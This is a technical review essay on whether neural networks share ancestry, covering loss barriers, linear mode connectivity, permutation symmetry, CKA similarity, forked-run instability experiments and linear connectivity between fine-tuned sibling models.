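# Shared initialization, linear mode connectivity and model merging as evidence of ancestry in neural networks

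## Two explanations for similar networks, and why averaging weights bears on them

Two neural networks can resemble each other because both descend from the same trained weights, or because two training runs with no common origin arrived at the same solution. A crude test that helps to distinguish these cases is to average the networks weight by weight and check whether the result still works. It usually does when the models descend from one trained network. When they started from different random weights, the average usually fails, and reordering their neurons before averaging often doesn't fix it.

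A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's architecture is the number of layers and units and the connections between them. For a given architecture, the weights determine which function the network computes.

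Training starts from random weights, called the random initialization. An algorithm, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), runs small batches of examples through the network, measures the errors with a number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly to lower it. Two runs from identical starting weights still diverge, because the examples come in a different random order and, with images, under different random crops and flips. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) calls this randomness SGD noise.

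A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at any moment of training. Developers of large models rarely start again from random weights for each new purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they first pre-train a base model on a very large body of data, often the most computationally intensive stage, and then fine-tune it with further training on curated feedback and specialised data. A fine-tuned model's weights are therefore a modified version of the base model's checkpoint, and two models fine-tuned separately from one checkpoint are siblings. The US telecommunications agency NTIA counts pre-trained weights, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned weights as model weights, and a single lineage can contain all three.

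When an input passes through a network, each hidden layer (any layer between input and output) produces a list of numbers called activations, one per unit. They are the network's internal representation of that input. Two networks can give the same answers with different activations, and they can also have near-identical activations even when their weights look nothing alike. The second possibility causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

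### Descent and convergence

Biologists met the same problem long ago. They call a similarity homology when it is due to common ancestry. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (McCune and Schimenti, 2012) adopts this definition. A similarity that evolved independently in separate lineages is called analogy, or convergence. The wings of birds and bats are an example of both. They are homologous as forelimbs, because the common ancestor of the two animals had forelimbs, but analogous as wings, because birds and bats evolved flight independently.

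So whether two things are alike by descent depends on which feature is meant, and the same is true of networks. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same base model on legal contracts. The two models very likely inherited whatever they both encode about grammar. But if both have a unit that detects indemnity clauses and the base model had none, each acquired it separately.

Convergence between networks does happen. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found repeating patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in how language models encode the numbers 0 to 999. The patterns appeared in every system they examined, from current large models to the word embeddings of a decade earlier. They trace the patterns to the training text and to the way models split text into units; even the counts of how often each number occurs in the corpus have the same periods. But the similarity was limited.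 An LSTM (an older, recurrent design) developed a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a simple linear classifier could recover a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings and did no better than chance on the LSTM's. Researchers disagree about how far convergence extends in general; Huh and colleagues (2024), as Fu and colleagues summarize them, argue that models are approaching one shared statistical picture of reality.

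### Four things two networks can share

Two networks can share a random initialization, a trained checkpoint, training data, and an architecture. Only a shared initialization or checkpoint counts as ancestry, because it means the two networks once had the same weights.

A random start contains nothing learned, but it gives each unit arbitrary starting values, so two runs from it begin with the same units in the same places. A trained checkpoint also has learned features in those places. In *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks through their weights, Crisostomi (2026) says fine-tuned models are easy to merge partly because pre-training has already fixed the arrangement of their neurons.

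Networks can have the same training data and architecture without ever having shared a weight. Networks trained from different random initializations, which researchers in this field call independent, very often share both.

| Pair of networks | Random start | Trained checkpoint | Training data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned versions of one base model | shared | shared | shared up to the checkpoint, perhaps after | shared |
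| Two runs from one set of untrained weights, on one dataset | shared | not shared | shared | shared |
| Two runs from different random starts, on one dataset | not shared | not shared | shared | shared |
| A transformer and an LSTM trained on the same text | not shared | not shared | shared | not shared |

The sibling models in the top row share a checkpoint, and therefore also the random initialization, architecture and training data behind it. Similarity between siblings doesn't establish that ancestry caused it, because the data and architecture would have produced some of that similarity anyway. The ancestry effect is the part that exists only because of the shared weights, and isolating it requires comparing the siblings with independent networks of the same architecture trained on the same data.

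### The loss barrier

Write all the weights of network A as one long list $\theta_A$, and those of network B, which must have the same architecture, as $\theta_B$. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $(1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B$ is itself a network. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1 the mixtures trace a straight line from A to B, with the plain average at the midpoint. The loss barrier is the height of the hump on that line:

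$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier is about zero, and a region of weight space in which trained networks connect in this way is a basin. Frankle and colleagues, who defined the property, worked with the error rate in place of the loss. They tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures and accepted a rise of less than 2% as connected, to allow for noise. The worst mixture generally lies near the midpoint, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, note, so plain averaging, the simplest form of model merging, is close to the hardest test on the line.

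*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) uses another version of the formula, which subtracts the weighted mean of the two networks' losses at each $\lambda$ instead of the same simple mean everywhere. The two versions agree when the networks have about equal loss, but differ when one network is worse. For example, if the loss rises in a straight line from 0.1 at one end to 0.3 at the other, the simple mean gives a barrier of 0.1 and the weighted mean gives zero.

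Either way, the barrier measures only the worst point on the line and never falls below zero, so it misses any mixtures with lower loss than both ends. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which introduced a well-known family of algorithms for reordering neurons, includes an example of such mixtures on a line between two networks. Kiss and colleagues measured similar gains in image classifiers widened sixteenfold. After reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, they mixed in about a tenth of its weights, and accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. The gain was small but consistent across a hundred measurements.

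*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two known ways to obtain a linearly connected pair of networks. One is to train both from a shared starting point, and the other is to train them independently and then reorder the neurons of one.

### A network that cannot be averaged with its own copy

The numbering of units inside a hidden layer is arbitrary. Take a layer with weight matrix $W_1$, nonlinear function $\phi$ and next-layer weights $W_2$, so that input $z$ yields $W_2\,\phi(W_1z)$. Now reorder the hidden units with a permutation matrix $P$, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing connections along with it. Crisostomi sets out the calculation: because $\phi$ acts on each unit separately, $P$ passes straight through it, and

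$$W_2P^{\top}\phi(PW_1z)=W_2P^{\top}P\,\phi(W_1z)=W_2\,\phi(W_1z).$$

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of $d$ units has $d!$ orderings and the counts multiply across layers, so a network with two hidden layers of ten units each has about 13 trillion equivalent weight settings.

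The smallest useful example is a network with two hidden units and no biases. The first unit computes relu(x), the second computes relu(−x), and their output weights are 1 and −1. Only the first unit is active when x is positive and only the second when x is negative, and the output is x in both cases. We then swap the two units, along with their connections, and average the weights of the two versions.

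| | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | x |
| Swapped | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | x |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the midpoint, every weight cancels. Elsewhere on the line, the mixture outputs $(1-2\lambda)^2x$, which falls from x to 0 at the midpoint and then returns to x. With squared error as the loss and x as the correct answer, both ends have zero loss, while the average has the same loss as a network that always outputs 0. Trained networks behave similarly. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), interpolating between two reordered versions of one trained network tends to produce a high loss barrier.

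Differences in scale can also make averaging fail, even when the neurons are numbered the same way. With relu, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 doesn't change the function. But if you do this to both units of the original network and average the result with the unmodified version, the output is about 25.5x. Larger factors increase the error without limit. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves more generally that the barrier can be unbounded in networks whose last two layers can be rescaled this way, and that under further assumptions it stays unbounded even after some reordering of neurons. These are existence results, and ordinary training need not produce such unevenly scaled weights.

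A high barrier shows that two networks' weights do not correspond position by position, but the networks may still represent things the same way. In the two-unit case, they have the same features and compute the same function, yet the barrier is as high as it could be. Averaging can provide evidence of ancestry because siblings start with the same numbering of units, and averaging fails only if fine-tuning disturbs it. Independent networks have nothing to keep their numberings aligned.

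### Comparing activations instead of weights

To compare what two networks represent, a researcher needs a measure on which the numbering of units has no effect. The most widely used one here is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for this purpose. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and record one layer from each. This gives a matrix $X$ with a row per input and a column per unit, and a matrix $Y$ of the same kind for the other network, whose layer may have a different width. Subtract from every column its mean. Linear CKA is then

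$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In words: for each network, draw up a table of how alike every pair of inputs looks to that layer, and then measure how well the two tables agree. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations, renumbering the units or multiplying everything by one constant leaves it unchanged. Swapping the units in the two-unit network exchanges two columns of $X$, the table of input pairs stays exactly as it was, and CKA is 1 for a pair whose average is useless.

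Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure ignores too much if it disregards every invertible linear transformation of the activations. Such a measure cannot distinguish between any two representations that each have as many independent directions as there are inputs, which can easily happen in a wide layer. Kornblith and colleagues also tested several measures on ten convolutional networks with different random initializations. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best of several measures based on canonical correlation 15.1%.

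That check requires only that the matching layer score highest, not that the layers be the same. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In the last hidden layer of the networks analysed, which has 64 units, two independent networks shared only about ten directions, roughly one for each class of image in the dataset. Two layers can therefore score high while differing considerably in the directions where activations vary less. The formula also counts inherited and convergent features alike.

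### A low barrier without matching neurons

A zero barrier doesn't imply identical representations either. Suppose the toy network has four hidden units. Network A computes x with units 1 and 2 and has zeros everywhere else, while network B does the same with units 3 and 4. Averaging halves every non-zero weight. Each network's contribution passes through two layers of halved weights and comes out as x/4, so the total is x/2, which is correct up to a constant factor. The same arithmetic holds whatever features B's units compute, as long as A doesn't use those units.

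Ito and colleagues found something close to this in real networks. They averaged independent networks without reordering the neurons, and as they made the networks wider, the average improved until it nearly matched the originals. At 16 times the usual width, averaging lowered accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points for a simple network on handwritten digits and 1.3 points for VGG-11, an image classifier. At 32 times the usual width, it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for ResNet-20, another image classifier. The loss barrier also came close to zero once they rescaled the outputs by a constant, the same correction that the four-unit example needs. Accuracy stayed high even when they randomly shuffled the neurons before averaging, so a correspondence between neurons cannot explain the result.

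Their explanation is that most units in these very wide networks are almost inactive, and that the active units of one network overlap less with those of the other as width grows. Each network's weights also map the other's activations to nearly zero. The averaged network then behaves like an ensemble, with both networks running side by side in one set of weights. The two networks may still represent their inputs alike, and Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between independent networks rises toward 1 with width. But the zero barrier isn't evidence of that similarity, since the average would work with or without it.

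It is not proof of ancestry either, though the exception looks narrow. Ito and colleagues used small image datasets and strong weight decay, a training penalty that pushes weights toward zero. When they cut the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned in both VGG-11 and ResNet-20, even when the networks were very wide.

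## How much early training two runs must share to stay linearly connected

Sibling models usually survive averaging and independent networks usually don't. Between those cases lie pairs of runs that share only their random starting weights, or the first thousand steps of training, or half of it. Frankle and colleagues measured where in that range the barrier disappears. Their procedure, instability analysis, has four steps:

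1. Train a network from random weights for $k$ steps.
2. Make two exact copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each under different SGD noise.
4. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks, using error instead of loss.

The result is the network's instability at step $k$. The copies share only a random start when $k=0$, and a checkpoint when $k$ is larger. Frankle and colleagues repeated the procedure for many values of $k$ on five image classifiers, averaging the results over nine pairs each time. Interpretability researchers now call this design a forked-run experiment, and linear connectivity is a standard way to compare the branches, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

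### A shared random start is usually not enough

At $k=0$, the two copies of each network started with identical weights. For four of the five networks, each copy worked well by itself, but error on the straight line between them rose to the level of random guessing. These four were VGG-16 and ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes).

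The exception was LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights that classifies the handwritten digits in MNIST. Its error rose by less than one percentage point. Frankle and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in which small networks that started from the same random weights stayed linearly connected even though they trained on separate parts of MNIST.

A shared random start seems to be enough in these cases, but MNIST may be too easy a task to test this. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) drew the same kind of straight line between two MNIST networks with different random starts. Test error rose from 1.5% to only 3.2%, which would pass the 2% margin that Frankle and colleagues use. Yet there was a barrier in the training loss, which rose from 0.018 to 0.657. A small rise in error on MNIST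 is therefore weak evidence that two networks share anything.

### When the barrier disappears

Instability fell as $k$ grew, and every network became stable fairly early in training.

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
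| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The ImageNet figures hold only for error on test images, so they are less secure than the others. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point Frankle and colleagues tried.

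Copies that split later might stay connected only because they have less time to drift apart, and copies made at the last step are identical. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training both copies for the full number of steps after the split, regardless of $k$. They also restarted the learning rate schedule, which controls how far each step moves the weights and normally shrinks the steps as training goes on, so the copies went through the large early steps a second time. Instability was indistinguishable from that in the original analysis.

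This concern was minor for these two networks, since splitting at step 2,000 of 63,000 shortens the copies' separate training by only 3%. It matters more for the ImageNet networks, where the reduction is 16% to 20%, and Frankle and colleagues did not run the control on those networks.

The networks were far from fully trained when they became stable. ResNet-20 still misclassified a quarter of the test images, and both CIFAR-10 networks were closer to their random start than to their final weights. The copies then moved far apart. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between two finished copies was more than half the distance a network travels during training. Yet every mixture of the finished copies worked, and when Frankle and colleagues also mixed the copies at each epoch along the way, they generally found no barrier.

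It is unclear what changes in the network at this point. *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that runs with a shared early portion end up around a many-dimensional region of low loss, so mixing several finished networks works as well as mixing two. But simple measures of the loss landscape's convexity showed no obvious transition at the step after which runs end up around the same region.

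*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that runs stay linearly connected when they share the largest components of their weight matrices. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of components ordered by size, each with its own directions, called singular vectors. In linearly connected networks, the directions of the largest components closely match. Randomly perturbing these components long before they had settled raised a barrier between the finished networks and also removed the match. The paper proposes that the largest components account for most of what a network computes, so averaging preserves performance if both networks share them and destroys it otherwise. This is plausible, but a strong enough perturbation might have caused the two effects independently.

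### Connected networks can still disagree

Frankle and colleagues found that sharing a basin did not make full-sized MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks behave more alike. They counted the images that two copies classified differently. The count hardly depended on $k$, and it did not drop when the barrier vanished and the copies could be averaged.

Pruned networks behaved differently. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20, deleted the smallest weights in repeated rounds until about 17% remained, reset the remaining weights to their values at step $k$, and ran the same analysis on the pruned network. Unstable pairs disagreed on about 1,100 test images, half the maximum possible given their accuracy, while stable pairs disagreed on about 350, or 21% of the maximum.

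The pruned networks also became stable sooner, at epoch 5 instead of 18 for ResNet-50. One possible reason is that the two copies share more than their first $k$ steps, because both also inherit the choice of which weights to keep, which comes from a complete training run.

*On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity* also found that networks around one low-loss region share few correct predictions, even when each network is accurate. Networks from different regions share even fewer. The difference hints at some inherited agreement, but the number of shared correct predictions also shrinks when more networks are compared.

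### One changed weight

SGD noise shows only roughly when training is sensitive. It acts at every step after the split, so the instability measured at step $k$ also reflects all later steps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise by fixing the random initialization, the order of examples, the crops and flips, and the order of operations on the hardware. They confirmed that two such runs finished with exactly the same weights. Then they disturbed one copy once, at a chosen step, and continued training both on identical batches, so any barrier at the end must come from that disturbance.

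Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation follows the gradient of a separately drawn batch, as if one copy had taken an extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation adds random noise to the weights. They measured the size of each relative to the network's weights at initialization, so a perturbation of 0.01 is about 1% as large as the starting weights. In the main experiments, they trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps.

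At the very start of training, batch perturbations of 0.01% produced large barriers. Kwok and colleagues then applied perturbations of the same relative size to ever smaller fractions of the weights, down to one weight in about a million. Changing this single weight by roughly a ten-thousandth of its typical starting size still produced a barrier. Ordinary hardware introduces much larger differences between runs, so even two runs with the same seed and data order may end in different basins unless someone makes the arithmetic repeatable.

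*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) had already shown that changing the last binary digit of one first-layer weight produced about as much variation between finished models as other sources of randomness did. Kwok and colleagues added that the resulting networks are no longer linearly connected.

This sensitivity fades quickly. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations 0.5% of the way through training, or about 125 steps in, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only a perturbation of 10% of the starting scale produced any barrier. The direction of the perturbation made little difference at the start, when both kinds led to high barriers, but it mattered later.

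The 0.5% here is consistent with the 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for the same architecture, because one disturbance is much milder than fresh noise at every remaining step. Kwok and colleagues compared the two methods directly, scaling their perturbation to match a single step of SGD noise. As expected, the single perturbation gave lower barriers. The 3% figure is the relevant one for two ordinary training runs with different data orders throughout.

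Increasing the learning rate more slowly at the start of training reduced the barriers, as did using a shallower, wider network. Combining these changes reduced the barriers further but did not eliminate them at initialization. The main text and appendix of *The Butterfly Effect* give opposite accounts of the effects of batch size and weight decay, so those effects are best left open.

The distance between the two copies did not grow exponentially during training, although the simplest mathematical model of chaos predicts that it would. It also grew in nearly the same way for all sizes of perturbation. Kwok and colleagues do not explain the mechanism.

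Large language models may also have sensitive periods after the beginning of training. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that sensitivity during pre-training concentrates in identifiable windows. At one sensitive checkpoint, a weight perturbation of $10^{-5}$ changed 35.7% of the model's top predictions and 16.2% of its benchmark answers after 200 further steps, while the validation loss stayed close to that of the unperturbed run. These changes don't establish that the two runs lost linear connectivity, because the CIFAR-10 results show that two networks can disagree on many examples without any barrier between them.

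### Reordering the neurons does not repair the split

An early disturbance might only change which neuron ends up with which role, so that the two diverged copies are the same network with its neurons in a different order. If so, reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's should remove the barrier.

Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the ordering of neurons that brings the two sets of weights closest together, but the barriers did not fall. They concede that a better, more computationally demanding algorithm might succeed, since the search isn't guaranteed to find the best ordering. But they consider it unlikely, because the same kind of matching lowers barriers at least somewhat between networks with different random starts, and here it did not lower them at all. The copies seem to have learned different functions, which renumbering the neurons cannot undo.

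Their measurements of activations support this reading. They compared the last block of each pair of networks using an angular version of CKA, the arccosine of the usual score. The angle is 0 for matching representations and $\pi/2$ for dissimilar ones. It was larger for earlier and larger perturbations and for pairs with higher barriers. Pairs with no barrier still had an angle above zero.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that disagreement between full-sized copies is independent of stability, because the two experiments cover different ranges. In instability analysis, the copies always train on data in different orders after the split. When Kwok and colleagues disturbed one copy slightly and late in training, both copies then trained on exactly the same batches, so some of their pairs could be expected to finish nearly identical.

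The correlation with CKA also doesn't measure an ancestry effect, since all of these pairs share a random start.

### The seed or the first thousand steps

Two networks usually need to share some early training, not just a random initialization, to be linearly connected. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is the clearest example. Garipov and colleagues trained two copies from different random initializations, and test error on the line between them reached 90%, which is chance for ten classes. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies from the same initialization, and error still reached chance. When the copies also shared their first 1,000 training steps, error no longer rose along the line between them.

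Error cannot rise much above chance level, so this test might miss a small advantage from sharing a seed, but any such advantage is far too small to make averaging work. If averaging two ordinary-sized networks works well, a shared checkpoint is a much better explanation than a shared seed. A poor result does not rule out a shared random start, or even a short stretch of shared training.

### Curved paths join almost any two solutions

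A barrier on the straight line doesn't mean that two networks are cut off from each other. Garipov and colleagues connected networks with different random starts by paths that bend once. Take the finished networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and a third set of weights $\theta_M$ for the bend:

$$\phi(t)=\begin{cases}(1-2t)\,\theta_A+2t\,\theta_M, & 0\le t\le\tfrac12\\[2pt](2-2t)\,\theta_M+(2t-1)\,\theta_B, & \tfrac12\le t\le 1\end{cases}$$

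The two ends stay fixed. At each training step, the algorithm picks a random $t$, computes the loss of the network $\phi(t)$, and adjusts $\theta_M$ to lower it. After many steps the whole path has low loss. A variant replaces the two straight pieces with a smooth curve.

For VGG-16, error reached 90% on the straight line but at most 7.0% on the smooth curve, about the same as at the two ends. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the highest error was 98.8% on the line and 26.1% on the curve, compared with 24.4% at the ends. Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths in the same year with a different method.

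These curved paths are poor evidence of ancestry because they also exist between networks that have no shared ancestry. They are also fitted to the data. A straight line has no adjustable parts, so a low barrier along it is a property of the two networks. A curved path has as many adjustable weights as a whole network, and an algorithm trains them on the data until loss along the path is low. If the path has one bend, at $\theta_M$, each half is a straight line with low loss, so $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are each linearly connected to $\theta_M$ but not to each other.

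Garipov and colleagues describe a path that preserves accuracy between any two relu classifiers without batch normalization (a common step that rescales activations), and it can be built without a search. Multiplying every weight matrix in an $n$-layer network by a positive number $t$, and the biases of layer $i$ by $t^i$, multiplies the outputs by $t^n$, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. The path shrinks network A almost to zero in this way, passes through zero, and grows network B back from there. Accuracy never falls below that of the worse network, except at zero itself. The loss rises substantially along the path, so this isn't a low-loss connection, but it shows that a path can preserve accuracy while revealing little about the networks it connects.

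The trained curves are less trivial than that, and they pass through networks that differ from one another. An ensemble of 50 points along one ResNet-164 path had an error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% for an ensemble of its two ends. A low-loss path can therefore lead gradually from one solution to a quite different one.

Recent work has extended such paths to more kinds of network. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) move a network towards its target a few layers at a time. After each small move, they rescale the weights and retrain briefly until the loss is low again, repeating the process thousands of times. The method consistently connected ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds, in at least ten pairs, with training loss around 0.04 or less. One path took 21 hours on a high-end processor. In *Mode Connectivity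 Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) adapted the procedure to an image generator and a model that matches pictures with captions, again connecting independent networks. Because the procedure involves so much retraining, success depends heavily on the search, and the two original networks need very little in common.

### Was the ResNet-50 pair independent?

Claims about curved paths depend on the models at the two ends being independent, and Tian and colleagues dispute that they were in the best-known results. They write that Garipov and colleagues reported a path between two ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, and that both models came from one pretrained network, which would make them siblings in this report's terms.

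Garipov and colleagues started from a single pretrained ResNet-50, trained it for five more epochs, and saved several versions along the way. Combining the predictions of four models, including the original, lowered the error from 23.87% to 23.31%. These four models share a checkpoint, but Garipov and colleagues used them as an ensemble and reported no curved path between two ResNet-50s. Their path experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small language dataset, with networks they describe as having different random initializations.

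A second complaint about those smaller networks is that the training script Garipov and colleagues released sets the random seed to 1 by default, so two runs get the same random start unless the user changes the seed. This is a fault, but it doesn't show that the published pairs shared a start, because the script uses the PyTorch library and the paper states that its path experiments ran in TensorFlow. The 90% error on the straight line can't show whether they did either, since a shared random start also leads to chance-level error.

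Tian and colleagues also ran the released method on two VGG-16 networks with different seeds, and the training loss on the path exceeded 1.15, compared with the maximum of 0.04 reported in the original paper for that architecture. They tested only one pair, trained with different code, so the discrepancy gives more reason to doubt the method's reliability than the existence of the paths. Tian and colleagues' own algorithm finds paths between networks whose weights are almost uncorrelated.

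Tian and colleagues used the faulty script to train two VGG-16 networks with its default seed and a third with another seed. They then compared the weights layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The two networks with the same seed scored between 0.45 and 0.98, depending on the layer, while no layer scored above 0.08 when the seeds differed. In PyTorch the seed normally also fixes the order of training examples, so the networks with the same seed probably shared that order as well as their starting weights. Some of the similarity may also come from starting weights that training hardly changed. Even so, comparing weights directly can reveal a common seed in networks that are no longer linearly connected.

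## Models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint

In the experiments so far, both copies of a network kept training on the same task after they split. Fine-tuning usually changes the task. The models often get new output layers and may train on data quite unlike the pretraining data. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested whether models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint still end up in the same loss basin.

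They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on four datasets. Three came from DomainNet, which has pictures of the same 345 kinds of object in different styles: photographs ("real"), clip art, and quick drawings ("quickdraw"). The fourth was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. Each training set had 50,000 images. For comparison, they also trained the same architecture from random weights on the same images.

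They generally found no barrier between siblings on any of the four datasets, and some mixtures of two siblings performed slightly better than either one. Networks trained from random weights had clear barriers between them. Starting two such networks from the same random weights made the barriers only slightly smaller, consistent with Frankle and colleagues' results. On the X-rays, there was a small barrier even between the best and last checkpoints of a single run from random weights.

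Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can stay linearly connected even when their fine-tuning data differ. Because the DomainNet sets share their classes, Neyshabur and colleagues could interpolate between the weights of a model fine-tuned on clip art and one fine-tuned on photographs, and performance rose in the middle of the line. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports a similar result for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP models fine-tuned with SGD on three different training sets, each with one example per class, had low loss along the lines between them, even though the models were about as far from each other as from the checkpoint.

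### What siblings share besides a basin

Neyshabur and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the weights of each pair.

| Dataset | Two siblings | Two networks from random weights | Sibling and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet real | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| DomainNet clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| DomainNet quickdraw | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 |

On the photographs, siblings were about four times closer together than networks trained from random weights. The last column shows that the siblings also moved partly in the same direction. Two models that each moved 165 units from the checkpoint in unrelated directions would be about 233 units apart, but the siblings were 193 apart. On the X-rays, the expected distance would be about 336, and the actual distance was 200. So siblings are close partly because fine-tuning changed them in similar ways,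 as well as because they inherited the same weights. Distance is an unreliable substitute for the barrier, because in the X-ray row the two kinds of pair are almost equally far apart but only one kind has a large barrier.

The CKA scores for the X-ray models follow the same pattern. ResNet-50 has an initial convolution followed by four groups of layers:

| Part of the network | Two siblings | Sibling and checkpoint | Two networks from random weights |
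|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| Layer 1 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| Layer 2 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.0004 |
| Layer 3 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.0004 |
| Layer 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The near-zero scores in the last column conflict with other work, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Siblings were most alike near the input and least alike near the output, where features are more specific to the task. At every depth, they were also more similar to each other than to their checkpoint, which retained features alone cannot explain. The results were less regular for clip art, where siblings scored only 0.19 in layer 1 and were closer to the checkpoint than to each other in two of the five rows.

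There is only weak evidence that siblings also make more of the same mistakes. On clip art, two siblings disagreed (one right, the other wrong) on 1,203 test images, while two networks trained from random weights disagreed on 1,631. But the siblings were much more accurate, at 74.3% against 57.9%, so they had fewer mistakes to disagree about. About 16% of each sibling's mistakes were on images the other classified correctly, compared with about 13% for the networks trained from random weights. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is nearly the same for both pairs, at roughly 0.78 for the siblings and 0.77 for the others.

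The X-rays allow a fairer comparison because both kinds of network made similar numbers of mistakes on most of the five conditions. There, the siblings disagreed on 16% to 32% fewer images, depending on the condition. This suggests that shared ancestry has a modest effect on behaviour, although the figures come from one pair of each kind.

None of these comparisons fully isolates ancestry. The fine-tuned models share a checkpoint, but they were also pretrained on ImageNet, unlike the networks trained from random weights. Two networks pretrained separately on ImageNet and then fine-tuned would be a better control.

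A checkpoint can also affect training in ways that have little to do with visual features. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the target images into blocks and shuffled them, in the extreme case moving every pixel separately. This destroys shapes and textures but keeps the distribution of pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller. But the checkpoint still made training faster, because training from random weights slowed drastically on shuffled images while training from the checkpoint did not.

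### Siblings in two basins

Text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint can end up in different basins, unlike these image models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found this by comparing fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early transformer language model, on three tasks.

The clearest case was MNLI, a task where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Juneja and colleagues used 100 models that McCoy and colleagues (2020) had fine-tuned from the same BERT checkpoint. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new output layer. For each pair, Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any segment of the line between the two models. Grouping the models by these gaps gave two clusters, one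 with 88 models and one with 12. Models within a cluster were well connected, and models from different clusters tended to have barriers between them.

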